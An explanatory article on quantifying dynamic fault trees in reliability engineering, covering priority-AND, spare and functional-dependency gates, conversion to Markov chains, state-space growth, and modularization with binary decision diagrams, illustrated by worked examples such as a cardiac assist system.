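# Quantifying dynamic fault trees: Markov chains, modularization and simulation

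## Dynamic fault trees and the numbers sought from them

A fault tree is a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine to make a whole system fail. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the method in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga's 2015 survey, *Fault tree analysis*, and it has since spread to aircraft, nuclear power, cars and process engineering. The original kind of tree represents only which parts have failed. A dynamic fault tree also represents the order of failures, spare parts held in reserve, and failures that cause other parts to fail. Engineers draw dynamic fault trees largely to calculate a number, most often the probability that the system fails before its mission ends.

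### Basic events and static gates

The leaves of the tree are basic events. Each is a single component failure or error, with a probability distribution for when it happens. The root is the top event, the failure of the whole system. The gates in between pass failures upward, and a gate fails once its inputs have failed in the way its type requires. Although the diagram is called a tree, one basic event may feed several gates, so it is strictly a graph without cycles.

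Static gates come in three types. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed, an OR gate when at least one has, and a k-out-of-n gate when at least k of its n inputs have. A NASA tutorial by Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1993), *Advanced Fault Tree Applications Using HARP*, has a small computer as its example, with three processors, two memories and one bus. The computer works as long as one processor can reach one memory over the bus. Its tree is an OR gate over three things: an AND of the processors, an AND of the memories, and the bus. If the parts fail independently, and by the end of the mission each processor has failed with probability p, each memory with probability m and the bus with probability b, then the computer has failed with probability

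1 − (1 − p³)(1 − m²)(1 − b).

This formula does not depend on the order in which parts fail, so an engineer who knows which parts have failed at any moment can tell whether the computer is down.

### When the list is not enough

For some ordinary systems, knowing which parts have failed isn't enough to tell whether the system has failed, because the order of the failures also matters. Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1992), in *Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems*, describe one with a primary unit, a standby unit, and a switch that brings in the standby when the primary fails. If the switch breaks after the standby has taken over, the system keeps running because it no longer needs the switch. If the switch breaks before the primary does, the same two parts end up broken, but the system fails with the primary because nothing can bring in the working standby.

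The three authors, Dugan at Duke University and the other two at NASA, were concerned with computers that have to keep running after a fault. Their 1992 paper models a fault-tolerant parallel processor, the avionics of an advanced tactical fighter, and a hypercube, a computer whose processors exchange messages along the edges of a cube. These machines bring in spares and work around damage as they run. Reliability engineers usually described that behaviour with Markov models, but building one by hand for any but the simplest system was, in the paper's words, "tedious and error prone". Dugan and the NASA authors proposed that engineers keep drawing fault trees, with added gates for order and spares, and have a program derive the Markov model. Their program was HARP, the Hybrid Automated Reliability Predictor. They had introduced the new gates in a 1990 conference paper, though the gate for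 order is older, and they trace it to a 1976 paper by Fussell, Aber and Rahl.

### PAND, SPARE and FDEP

The dynamic gates are PAND, SPARE and FDEP. Tools differ in a few corner cases, such as when two inputs fail at the same instant, but each gate's usual meaning is simple.

A priority AND (PAND) gate fails only if all its inputs fail in order from left to right. The standard example is a switch that breaks before the primary does. If the inputs fail in any other order, the gate can never fail from then on, and *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) calls it fail-safe. For the standby system, the top event is an OR of two gates, AND(primary, standby) and PAND(switch, primary).

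A SPARE gate has a primary input and one or more spares in a fixed order. When the unit in use fails, the next available spare replaces it, and the gate fails when the unit in use has failed and no spare is left. Several gates may share one spare, as a car's four wheels share the one in the boot. The spare then goes to whichever gate needs it first and is no longer available to the others, so the order of failures matters here too, even if the tree has no PAND gate.

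A spare may also fail while it waits. A hot spare has the same failure rate waiting as in use, a cold spare cannot fail until it is in use, and a warm spare has a waiting failure rate somewhere in between. The waiting rate is the in-use rate multiplied by the dormancy factor d, which is 0 for a cold spare and 1 for a hot one. In the hypercube of the 1992 paper, an active processor has a failure rate of 1.99 per million hours and a warm spare has a rate of 1.0, so d is about one half.

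The functional dependency (FDEP) gate has one trigger and a number of dependent events. When the trigger occurs, all the dependent events occur too. For example, if a network element fails, every processor attached to it is cut off, but a processor that fails by itself does not affect the network element. Even a cold spare can be lost this way if it depends on a network element that fails. The gate's own output is irrelevant because the gate affects the tree only through the events it forces.

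Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that if nothing is repaired, an engineer can avoid FDEP gates by replacing each dependent event with an OR of that event and the trigger. FDEP gates are still useful for mutual dependence. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a power system and a thermal control system that each need the other. Ordinary gates would create a loop in the tree, which the method forbids, and a pair of FDEP gates avoids it.

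The 1992 paper includes one more gate, which forces events to happen in a given order, whereas PAND only detects the order. A cold SPARE can usually replace the order-forcing gate. The basic vocabulary is still in use, and *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes PAND as a gate that triggers when its events occur in their predefined order.

### Rates, unreliability and mean time to failure

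To get numbers from a tree, each basic event needs a distribution. The usual choice is the exponential distribution, which has a single parameter, the rate λ. If the component is still working, the chance that it fails within the next short interval h is about λh, however old the component is. It follows that the component has failed by time t with probability

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

and that its mean lifetime is 1/λ. A spare that waits with dormancy factor d has the rate dλ instead, so Katoen and Stoelinga, in *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods*, give 1 − e^(−dλt) for its chance of failing in waiting. The constant rate is an assumption, and a part that wears out violates it. What it buys is that a working component is always as good as new, so an analyst never has to keep track of ages.

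A processor in the 1992 parallel machine has a failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Its mean lifetime is therefore about 9,100 hours, a little over a year, and its chance of failing during a ten-hour mission is about 0.0011.

Analysts want the same two quantities for the whole system. Let T be the time of the top event. The unreliability for a mission of length t is the probability P(T ≤ t), and the reliability is one minus that. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the expected value of T, which equals the integral of the reliability over t from zero to infinity.

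A primary unit with one spare shows how the MTTF and unreliability depend on the spare gate. Suppose each unit fails at rate 1 in use, the spare fails at rate d on standby, and the mission lasts 1 time unit. The first failure of either unit occurs at rate 1 + d, and the survivor then fails at rate 1, so the MTTF is 1/(1 + d) + 1. This gives 2 for a cold spare (d = 0), 1.67 for a warm spare with d = 0.5, and 1.5 for a hot spare (d = 1), compared with 1 for no spare. The corresponding unreliabilities are 0.2642, 0.3426 and 0.3996, compared with 0.6321 for no spare.

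MTTF can be a poor guide when missions are short. A hot spare raises this system's MTTF by only 50%, but on a mission of length 0.01 it reduces unreliability from 0.00995 to 0.000099, a hundredfold improvement. Dugan and colleagues assumed short missions throughout and reported unreliability.

Dugan and colleagues used it to compare layouts of the parallel processor. Sixteen processors are connected to four network elements and form four groups, each with three active members and a spare. A group fails when fewer than two of its members are active, and the machine fails if any group fails. In the original layout, all the spares are hot and connected to the same network element. They found that making the spares cold cuts the unreliability over ten hours by about a third, while keeping them hot but connecting one to each network element raises it five- to tenfold. Unreliability rises in the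 second case because the loss of two network elements takes away two active members of some group together with the spares that could have replaced them, whereas in the original layout no two network elements can bring down a group by themselves.

### PAND(A, B) worked out

A PAND gate with inputs A and B can illustrate how much the order of failures affects the answer. A has failure rate 1, B has failure rate 2, and the mission has length 1. In the standby system, A would be the switch and B the primary.

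The gate fails within the mission if A fails at some time a, and B fails after a but before 1. The density of A's failure time is e^(−a). The probability that B fails between a and 1 is e^(−2a) − e^(−2). Multiplying these and adding up over all values of a gives

∫₀¹ e^(−a) (e^(−2a) − e^(−2)) da = (1 − e^(−3))/3 − e^(−2)(1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 0.2312.

A static AND over the same two events needs no integral, since it is enough that both fail by time 1:

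(1 − e^(−1))(1 − e^(−2)) ≈ 0.5466.

An engineer who ignored the order of the failures would overestimate the gate's failure probability by a factor of more than two. The difference, 0.3154, is the probability that both parts fail with B failing first. Even if the engineer finds both parts broken at the end of the mission, the probability that the gate has failed is only 42 per cent.

Stamatelatos and colleagues note that with exponential lifetimes the switch fails before the primary with probability λS/(λP + λS), where λS and λP are the failure rates of the switch and the primary. Here that is 1/3. This fraction applies when the two components have unlimited time in which to fail. Given that both have failed within a limited mission, the two orders are closer to equally likely, and for very short missions the probability of each approaches one half. Multiplying the static answer by 1/3 therefore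 gives 0.1822, which is about a fifth too low.

The gate eventually fails with probability 1/3 and otherwise never fails, so its MTTF is infinite even though it may well fail soon. An MTTF is informative only for a tree whose top event is certain to happen eventually.

Unlike a static gate, a PAND gate can become less likely to fail when one of its components becomes less reliable. If B's rate rises from 2 to 10, the probability that the gate fails within the mission drops from 0.2312 to 0.0909, because B now tends to fail before A. Ruijters and Stoelinga regard this behaviour as a warning sign, often of a modelling error or a poor design. In the standby system, the drop does not make the whole system safer, because a primary that fails early puts the load on the standby sooner, which raises the failure probability of the other branch of the tree.

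### Continuous-time Markov chains

One integral was enough for two components, but more components require nested integrals, so the founding method tracks the history with a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) instead. A CTMC consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a rate q(i, j) for each transition from a state i to a different state j. While the system is in state i, the probability that it jumps to j within a short interval h is about q(i, j)h, no matter how long it has been in i or how it got there. The time spent in i is therefore exponentially distributed, with a rate equal to the sum of the rates out of i, and the jump goes to j with probability q(i, j) divided by that sum.

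Exponential basic events fit this definition exactly, provided that the states record everything about the past that still matters. PAND(A, B) needs five states. The chain starts with both components working and moves at rate 1 to "A has failed" or at rate 2 to "B has failed". From "A has failed" it moves at rate 2 to "A, then B", where the gate has failed. From "B has failed" it moves at rate 1 to "B, then A", where the gate has not failed and never will. The unreliability is the probability of being in "A, then B" at the end of the mission. A chain whose states only listed the failed components would merge the two final states, even though the gate has failed in only one of them.

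## Turning a tree into a Markov chain, and why the chain grows so fast

The five states of PAND(A, B) are easy to find by hand. For a tree with twenty basic events, a program has to find its states, and it needs a rule that works for every tree. The HARP program already had one in 1992. DIFTree, a later program from the University of Virginia, applies this rule but builds a Markov chain only for trees with at least one dynamic gate (Gulati and Dugan, 1997, *A Modular Approach for Analyzing Static and Dynamic Fault Trees*). It solves static trees with a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph of a Boolean function.

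### The conversion, step by step

Stamatelatos and colleagues call the algorithm "conceptually simple", and in outline it is:

1. Create a starting state in which every basic event is working and every SPARE gate is using its primary.
2. Take a state that still needs expanding. For each basic event that can fail in it, make a copy of the state and mark that event as failed. If the event triggers an FDEP gate, mark the dependent events as failed too.
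3. Go up the tree from the leaves and evaluate each gate. If a SPARE gate switches to a spare, record which one it now uses and give that spare its in-use failure rate. If the inputs of a PAND gate have failed in the wrong order, mark the gate as fail-safe.
4. Look for the resulting state among those already found, and add it if it is new. Either way, draw a transition to it from the old state, labelled with the event's current failure rate.
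5. If the top event has failed, leave the new state unexpanded. Otherwise put it in the queue, and go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

The procedure always ends because, without repair, every transition adds at least one failed event. The chain therefore contains no cycles, and no path can be longer than the number of basic events.

Step 4 is delicate because the program has to decide when two states are the same. *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis* (Volk, Junges and Katoen, 2016) uses a modern version of the algorithm in which a state lists the status of every leaf and gate, the unit each SPARE gate is using, and whether each spare is active or waiting. Two histories that agree on all of this lead to the same state.

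A vehicle management system in the NASA handbook shows how much history the chain keeps. Three computers, A, B and C, share one spare. If A fails first and the spare replaces it, a later failure of C brings the system down, but if C fails first and the spare replaces it, the system survives a later failure of A. The chain therefore needs two states for the same two failed computers. It only has to record where the spare went, not the full order of failures. The four machines have 16 possible sets of failures, and the handbook's chain has 21 states.

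### A tree with three leaves

The example in Katoen and Stoelinga has three basic events, A, B and C, with failure rates α, β and γ. The top event is an OR of PAND(A, B) and a SPARE gate with B as primary and C as its spare. This is the standby system again, with A as the switch. While C waits, its failure rate is dγ.

The last column of the table gives the probability of each state at time 1 when α = 1, β = 2, γ = 2 and d = 0.5. With these values, the standby is the same kind of unit as the primary and is kept warm.

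| State | PAND(A, B) | Unit in use | Transitions | Probability at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | can still fail | B | α to A; β to B; dγ to C | 0.0183 |
| A | waiting for B | B | β to F; dγ to AC | 0.0315 |
| B | fail-safe | C | α to BA; γ to F | 0.0629 |
| C | can still fail | B | α to CA; β to F | 0.0315 |
| AC | waiting for B | B | β to F | 0.0270 |
| CA | waiting for B | B | β to F | 0.0270 |
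| BA | fail-safe | C | γ to F | 0.0541 |
| F | system failed | none | none | 0.7476 |

Each state is named after its failed events, in the order they failed. Any of A, B and C can fail first. If A fails first, B's failure is then enough to fail the PAND gate and leads directly to F. If B fails first, the SPARE gate switches to C, whose failure rate rises from dγ to γ, and the PAND gate can no longer fail. If C fails first, B has no replacement. The chain has eight states and twelve transitions.

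AC and CA have identical rows. No gate depends on the order of A and C, so a program that checks which orders matter can merge the two states. The handbook's algorithm does this, splitting a state only where some gate depends on the order.

If the standby is cold, d is zero and C cannot fail first, so states C, AC and CA drop out. Stamatelatos and colleagues draw this version with only four states because they also ignore switch failures that occur after the standby has taken over.

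### From the chain to the numbers

Let p_j(t) be the probability of being in state j at time t. It rises as probability flows in from other states and falls as it flows out:

dp_j/dt = Σ_i p_i(t) q(i, j) − p_j(t) E(j),

where q(i, j) is the rate from i to j and E(j) is the sum of all rates out of j. There is one such equation per state. The starting state has probability 1 at time zero, and the unreliability is the probability of F at the end of the mission.

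Since the chain has no cycles, a small one can be worked through from the start. The starting state has no inflow and a total outflow rate of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so its probability is e^(−4t). State A gains at rate 1 from the start and loses at rate 3, which gives e^(−3t) − e^(−4t). Carrying on to F gives

1 − 2e^(−2t) + e^(−4t),

or 0.7476 at time 1.

For large chains, programs commonly use uniformization. It replaces the changing exit rates by one clock that ticks at random with a constant rate Λ, at least as large as every exit rate. At each tick, a chain in state i jumps to j with probability q(i, j)/Λ and otherwise stays where it is. If P is the matrix of these probabilities, then

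p(t) = Σ_k e^(−Λt) (Λt)^k / k! · p(0) P^k,

with k running from zero upwards. The factor in front is the Poisson probability of exactly k ticks by time t, and p(0)P^k gives the state probabilities after k ticks.

In the example Λ can be 4. The first tick always breaks something. Whichever part broke, a single unit with rate 2 then carries the load without a spare, so every further tick brings the system down with probability 2/4. The probability that the system has failed is therefore 0 after one tick, 1/2 after two, 3/4 after three, and so on. Weighting these values by the Poisson probabilities for a mean of 4 again gives 0.7476. A program stops the sum once the remaining Poisson probability is small enough. Here, eighteen terms leave an error below one in a million.

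Computing each term takes one pass over the transitions, and long missions or fast transitions require many terms. The twenty parts of the fault-tolerant parallel processor have a combined failure rate of about 0.0018 per hour, so a ten-hour mission needs only a few terms. But Dugan and colleagues assume that the machine recovers from a transient fault in 3.6 seconds on average, a rate of 1,000 per hour. If recovery were an ordinary state of the chain, the same mission would need about 10,000 terms. HARP keeps recovery in a separate small model and adds its results to the main chain.

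Imperfect recovery can greatly increase the unreliability of a short mission. In the hypercube, the computer detects a processor error and switches in the spare 95% of the time, and otherwise the node fails. If the same figure applied to the takeover in the three-leaf tree, 5% of B's rate out of the starting state would go directly to F. This would raise the unreliability only from 0.748 to 0.753 for a mission of length 1, but would more than triple it, from 0.00039 to 0.00136, for a mission of length 0.01.

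The MTTF needs no time steps at all. Let m(i) be the expected time to reach F from state i, with m(F) = 0. The chain waits in i for 1/E(i) on average and then jumps, so

m(i) = 1/E(i) + Σ_j (q(i, j)/E(i)) m(j).

These are linear equations, one per state, and if the chain has no cycles, a program can solve them backwards from F. In the example, all six intermediate states have m = 1/2, the mean life of the last unit. The mean time in the start state is 1/4, so the MTTF is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. With the cold standby, it is 0.83.

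For a tree such as PAND(A, B), whose MTTF is infinite, Volk and colleagues suggest computing the expected time to failure given that the system eventually fails. If A has failure rate 1 and B has rate 2, this time is 1/3 for the first failure plus 1/2 for the second, or about 0.83.

Engineers now mostly do these calculations with a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes such quantities for any Markov model. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* describes a toolchain that turns trees of faults and attacks into dynamic fault trees and passes them to Storm, one such checker. The toolchain uses this approach instead of timed automata partly because the checking is much faster.

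### Counting the states

Each of n basic events has either failed or not, so a chain that ignores the order of failures has at most 2^n states. Each additional event doubles this limit.

Many chains have far fewer states than there are possible sets of failed parts. The NASA handbook has a memory system with five memory units, of which three must work, and two interface units that connect them. These seven parts have 128 possible sets of failures, but the chain has only 19 states because it stops once three memories are unavailable, and one failed interface makes two memories unavailable. Identical parts also reduce the number of states. For the computer with three processors, two memories and a bus, the handbook records only how many of each still work and multiplies the rates accordingly, so nine states are enough for 64 sets of failures.

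Order pushes the number the other way. Suppose a tree has a PAND gate over every pair of events, and the chain records the status of all of them. The states then have to distinguish every order in which any of the events can have failed. The first failure can be any of n events, the second any of the n − 1 left, and so on, which makes n!/(n − k)! histories with exactly k failures. Adding these up for k from 0 to n gives

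n! (1/0! + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/n!).

The sum in brackets quickly approaches e, about 2.718, so the total is close to e · n!.

| Basic events | Sets of failures | Ordered histories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 326 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,864,101 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,302,061,345 |

Real trees rarely come near the counts in the last column, because most gates ignore order and the algorithm merges histories that affect every gate in the same way. The growth in the middle column is harder to avoid and is the usual source of state-space explosion, in which the number of Markov states grows exponentially with the number of basic events.

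### The cascaded PAND system

The cascaded PAND system, a standard test case, shows how the two kinds of growth combine. Its top event is PAND(A, B), where B is PAND(C, D). The letters now stand for gates. A, C and D are each an AND of four basic events, and all twelve events have rate 1. The top gate is dynamic, and DIFTree does not split a tree below a dynamic gate, so the whole system must go into one chain.

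Katoen and Stoelinga reprint results for it from *A Rigorous, Compositional, and Extensible Framework for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis* (Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga, 2010). Galileo, an early program for dynamic fault trees, built a chain with 4,113 states and 24,608 transitions, and took 490 seconds to compute an unreliability of 0.00135.

Both sizes can be checked by hand. Twelve events have 4,096 sets of failures. For most of these, the order of failures makes no difference to any gate, but it does when C and D have both failed and A has not, because PAND(C, D) has then either failed or become fail-safe. The four events under A have 15 combinations in which A has not failed, so this adds 15 states. When all twelve events have failed, there are three possible outcomes instead of one: the top event has happened, PAND(C, D) failed before A, or PAND(C, D) never failed. That adds two more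 states, for a total of 4,113. The transitions also match, with 24,576 between the sets of failures and 32 out of the extra states.

So order accounts for only 17 of the states in a system made to test order. The rest are there because the chain records exactly which events have failed, although the four under each AND gate are interchangeable. (A program that joins small automata gets by with at most 133 states for this system, and a closed formula needs none.)

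One version of the fault-tolerant parallel processor was much harder to analyze with Galileo. Its chain had 32,757 states and 426,826 transitions, and the run took 13,111 seconds, more than three and a half hours. Galileo ran out of memory on some other versions. The reprinted table gives an identical size and running time for a second version with a different unreliability, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

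The parallel processor has eight times as many states as the cascaded PAND system and took 27 times as long. HARP had slowed down similarly in 1992. Dugan and colleagues cut off the parallel processor's chain after a given number of component failures instead of building all of it. For the layout with all hot spares on one network element, raising the cutoff from two failures to three increased the number of states from 123 to 961 and the running time from 99 to 2,653 seconds. With cold spares, the number of states rose from 225 to 2,301 and the running time from 99 to 5,055 seconds.

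Those times come from old machines, and computers are now much faster. Katoen and Stoelinga report that model checkers verify chains with several million states within a couple of minutes, and that building the chain now takes far longer than solving it. But when the number of states doubles with every event, a computer that can handle a thousand times as many states can handle only ten more events. Storing one eight-byte probability per state takes about 8.6 gigabytes for 30 events and 8.8 terabytes for 40. Gulati and Dugan mention a fault tree for the space station with about 1,600 basic events, which have about 4 × 10^481 possible sets of failures.

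Some reliability researchers have concluded from such numbers that a state-based approach to dynamic gates is not "realistic". Katoen and Stoelinga agree that trees with hundreds of nodes are common and that their chains can have billions of states, but they consider this conclusion far too pessimistic. They argue that model-checking techniques can shrink or avoid much of the chain and so analyse large trees in minutes.

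## Splitting a tree into independent modules

Combining independent subsystems into one chain can multiply their state counts, because the chain needs a state for every combination. Solving them separately only adds the counts. For three subsystems with 1,000 states each, Gulati and Dugan point out that three separate chains are easy to handle, unlike a single chain of 10⁹ states. They add that often only a very small part of a tree is dynamic, in which case most of it needs no chain.

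### Finding the modules

A module is a gate with everything below it, provided that nothing below it also feeds a gate elsewhere in the tree. The top gate itself may have several parents. If the basic events fail independently, a module's failure time is independent of everything outside the module, so an analyst can treat the module as one component when analysing the rest of the tree.

A program can find every module in time proportional to the size of the tree, with an algorithm from Dutuit and Rauzy (1996), in *A linear-time algorithm to find modules of fault trees*. It walks through the tree from the top, depth first and left to right, and numbers its steps. It visits each gate once on the way down and again on the way back up, after it has been through everything below. If it later meets the same gate through another parent, it notes the visit but does not go down again. A gate heads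 a module exactly when

- the first visit to each of its descendants comes after the first visit to the gate, and
- the last visit to each of its descendants comes before the second visit to the gate.

A descendant with an earlier or later visit must also hang from some other part of the tree.

Remenyte and Andrews (2006), in *Qualitative analysis of complex modularized fault trees using binary decision diagrams*, trace the walk on a small static tree. With some events relabelled, the top event is an OR of X and G1. G1 is an AND of Y and G2, G2 is an OR of f, g, Z and G4, and G4 is an AND of f, g and i. The walk's sixteen steps are Top, X, G1, Y, G2, f, g, Z, G4, f, g, i, G4, G2, G1, Top.

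| Gate | First visit | Second visit | Earliest visit below | Latest visit below | Module? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 16 | 2 | 15 | yes |
| G1 | 3 | 15 | 4 | 14 | yes |
| G2 | 5 | 14 | 6 | 13 | yes |
| G4 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 12 | no |

G4 fails the test because the walk had already reached f and g at steps 6 and 7. G2 passes because both places where f and g occur are below it. According to Gulati and Dugan, the algorithm takes a few milliseconds on a tree with several hundred gates and events.

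### Binary decision diagrams

If no event occurs twice in a static module, the module's failure probability can be calculated by multiplying probabilities gate by gate, from the bottom up. This method is not valid when events repeat. Basgöze and colleagues give an example in which the system fails if S fails, if A and B both fail, or if B and H both fail. Suppose S never fails and the other three each fail with probability 0.5. Each pair then fails with probability 0.25, and treating the pairs as independent gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. The correct probability is 0.375, because both pairs include B and so are not independent.

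A BDD avoids the error by asking about each event at most once on any path. It is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, ending in 1 (the system has failed) or 0 (it has not). For the example, the first question is whether S has failed. If so, the answer is 1. If not, the next question is about B, and if B works the answer is 0. If B has failed, the diagram asks about A and then, if A works, about H. Whatever function f a node represents, if it asks about an event x with failure probability p, then

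P(f) = p · P(f, given x failed) + (1 − p) · P(f, given x working).

Applying this from the bottom up gives s + (1 − s) · b · (a + (1 − a)h) for the example, where the lowercase letters are the failure probabilities. A program does one such calculation per node. The formula uses only the probability of each event at the chosen time, so the events can have any failure distribution.

To build the diagram, a program starts with a one-question diagram for each basic event and combines them gate by gate. The order of the questions strongly affects the size. Basgöze and colleagues give a five-event tree whose diagram has seven nodes in one order and six in another, and on large trees a bad order can make the diagram grow exponentially. They compared their BDD code, part of the Storm model checker, with two other programs, SCRAM and XFTA, on 215 static trees with up to 1,567 basic events. The largest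 diagrams had more than a million nodes. SCRAM's were generally smaller, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, mainly because it used a better order. On larger trees, Storm was slower than SCRAM at a single time point but more than ten times as fast at 10,000 time points, because it processes 1,024 time points at once.

### DIFTree and Galileo

DIFTree first marks each gate as static or dynamic. A static gate also counts as dynamic if one of its inputs is dynamic and does not head a module, because the two must then be solved together. DIFTree then solves the modules from the lowest upwards, using a BDD for each static module and a Markov chain for each dynamic one. After solving a module, it replaces the module with a basic event that has the computed probability. It solves the module headed by the top event last.

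Galileo, its successor, uses the same method. In *Galileo*, Dugan (2000) describes it as a prototype that finds the modules automatically and is meant for fault-tolerant computer systems. Both programs have been unavailable for more than a decade, which is partly why Basgöze and colleagues wrote their version for Storm.

The replacement step must also allow for imperfect recovery. A failure is "covered" if the system recovers from it, and "uncovered" if it brings the system down despite the redundancy. Gulati and Dugan therefore give the new basic event two numbers besides its probability: the fraction of the module's failures that are covered and the fraction that are not. Suppose two modules back each other up and each fails with probability 0.01. If every failure is covered, the system fails with probability 0.0001. If 5% of each module's failures are uncovered, that probability is 0.0011,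 so a program that left out the uncovered fraction would give a result too low by a factor of eleven.

### The cardiac assist system

The cardiac assist system, a hypothetical heart pump, is a standard example for the method. Its top event is an OR of three units, each a dynamic module.

- The CPU unit has a primary processor and a warm spare, both with failure rate 0.5 and the spare with dormancy factor 0.5. A crossbar switch and a system supervisor, each with rate 0.2, can also fail, and through an FDEP gate either failure takes out both processors.
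- The motor unit is the standby system of the previous section with a cold standby. Both motors have rate 1 and the switch has rate 0.01.
- The pump unit has two pumps that share one cold spare, all with rate 1. It fails when both SPARE gates have failed.

The CPU unit survives to time 1 if neither the switch nor the supervisor fails and at least one processor still works. The probability that neither the switch nor the supervisor fails is e^(−0.4) = 0.6703. The first processor failure occurs at rate 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the second at rate 0.5, so at least one processor still works with probability 3e^(−0.5) − 2e^(−0.75) = 0.8749. The unit therefore survives with probability 0.6703 × 0.8749 = 0.5864, and its unreliability is 0.4136.

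The motor unit survives if the first motor is still running, which has probability e^(−1) = 0.3679. It also survives if the first motor failed while the switch was working and the second motor has lasted since, which has probability e^(−1)(1 − e^(−0.01))/0.01 = 0.3660. The unreliability is 1 − 0.3679 − 0.3660 = 0.2661.

The pump unit fails when the third pump fails. Two pumps are running until the second failure, so the failures occur at rates 2, 2 and 1. The unit survives with probability 4e^(−1) − 5e^(−2) = 0.7948, so its unreliability is 0.2052.

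With each unit now a single event, the system's unreliability is

1 − 0.5864 × 0.7339 × 0.7948 = 0.6579.

Galileo and later tools give the same value. If equivalent states are not merged, the three separate chains have 4, 5 and 8 states, while a single chain for the whole system has 85 states, one for each of the 3 × 4 × 7 combinations of working states and one for failure.

The CPU unit also shows why FDEP gates need special treatment. The switch and the supervisor do not feed the SPARE gate, so a walk that ignored the FDEP gate would treat the two processors alone as a module, with an unreliability of 0.1251 instead of 0.4136. Basgöze and colleagues adapt the Dutuit–Rauzy algorithm to handle such links.

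### Modules below dynamic gates

DIFTree leaves a tree whole below a dynamic gate because one probability per input is not enough there. Evaluating a static gate at time t requires only the probability that each input has failed by t. The output of a PAND gate also depends on when each input failed, so evaluating it requires the whole distribution of each input's failure time.

Suppose the first input of a PAND gate is a module, an AND of two events with rate 1, and the second is a basic event with rate 1. The module fails by time 1 with probability 0.3996, as does an exponential basic event with rate 0.510. Replacing the module with this event changes the gate's unreliability at time 1 from the exact value of 0.0842 to 0.1162, which is 38% too high. The module seldom fails early because both its events have to fail, while the exponential event has its full failure rate from the start. Its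 more frequent early failures leave more time for the second input to fail afterwards. With the inputs swapped, the replacement gives a result that is 19% too low.

Kabir, Aslansefat and colleagues (2020), in *A Hybrid Modular Approach for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, accept an approximation. They split off static modules below dynamic gates, derive a failure rate from each module's probability, and use that rate in the model of the dynamic gate. They found the loss of accuracy acceptable on five examples. The PAND example is a reason for caution about extending that finding to other trees, at least where the derived rate is constant. Exact rules exist for a few positions, such as the first input of a PAND gate, but Basgöze and colleagues left them out because they rarely apply and lead to semi-Markov chains, in which the time spent in a state need not be exponentially distributed. Joining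 small automata avoids the problem because it keeps the full behaviour of each module.

### Mean time to failure

A system's MTTF cannot be calculated from its modules' MTTFs alone, even under a static gate. In the cardiac assist system, the MTTFs are 1.59 for the CPU unit, 1.99 for the motor unit and 2.00 for the pump unit. The system fails when the first unit fails, so its MTTF also depends on how each unit's failure time varies around its mean. If all three failure times were exponentially distributed, their rates would add up and the system's MTTF would be 0.61, but the true value is 0.86.

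An analyst can still approximate the MTTF from the modules by computing the system's reliability at many time points and adding up the area under the curve. For static trees, Basgöze and colleagues do this in two ways. One adds up the area over successive time intervals until an interval contributes less than 10⁻¹². The other maps the infinite time axis to the interval from 0 to 1 and takes a million samples by default. They suggest the same approximation for dynamic trees. It suits their version of the method, which gives each replaced module a list of probabilities, one per time point, and builds the module's Markov chain only once, keeping it in memory.

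### The time saved

Basgöze and colleagues compared three ways of computing unreliability on 124 dynamic trees. The first converts the whole tree into one CTMC. The second is an older form of modularization in Storm, which splits a tree only directly below the top event and uses no BDDs. The third is the new version, which replaces dynamic modules anywhere in the tree and solves the remaining static tree with a BDD. Each run was limited to five minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory on a desktop computer.

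The new version solved nearly all the trees within a second and was several orders of magnitude faster than the plain CTMC. On most trees it also computed 1,000 time points within a second. Its advantage over the older modularization was largest on 40 trees with 32 to 1,574 basic events, which it solved within 0.1 seconds. The older version, which could not split these trees and had to put each one into a single chain, took up to 100 seconds.

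Those 40 trees, however, were close to ideal for the new method. Basgöze and colleagues had made each one from a static tree by replacing one basic event with a small dynamic tree, a version of the fault-tolerant parallel processor with three dynamic gates. They also adapted eight railway trees to contain modules and removed irrelevant FDEP gates from eight trees for a vehicle guidance system, which brought the number of adapted trees to 56 out of 124. The other 68 came from a public benchmark collection. At least one of these shrank to a single basic event, which means that its only dynamic module was the whole tree and the method saves nothing on it.

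How much modularization helps therefore depends on where engineers put their dynamic gates. Basgöze and colleagues argue that dynamic parts commonly model single components and so sit near the bottom of the tree, where modularization helps most. They concede that large dynamic modules remain a problem. For those, a program has to reduce the Markov chain itself.

### Dependencies between distant events

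Andrews and Tolo point out in *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)* that, in real systems, maintenance can link components in different parts of a tree. Two heat exchangers may belong to separate cooling systems, but if replacing one means shutting down the plant, engineers will replace both at once. Failed components may also queue for the same repair team. The smallest module that contains both linked components may be the whole tree, and its Markov chain would then include every unrelated component as well.

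Earlier work looked for the smallest part of the tree that needs a Markov chain. Sun and Andrews (2004), in *Identification of independent modules in fault trees which contain dependent basic events*, did so because the computation required for a Markov analysis depends largely on the size of the model. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2012), in *Identification method of independent module for dynamic fault tree*, converted the fault tree into a second tree that records which nodes depend on each other, then used it to find the smallest independent modules. Neither approach helps if two dependent events are in different branches directly under the top gate.

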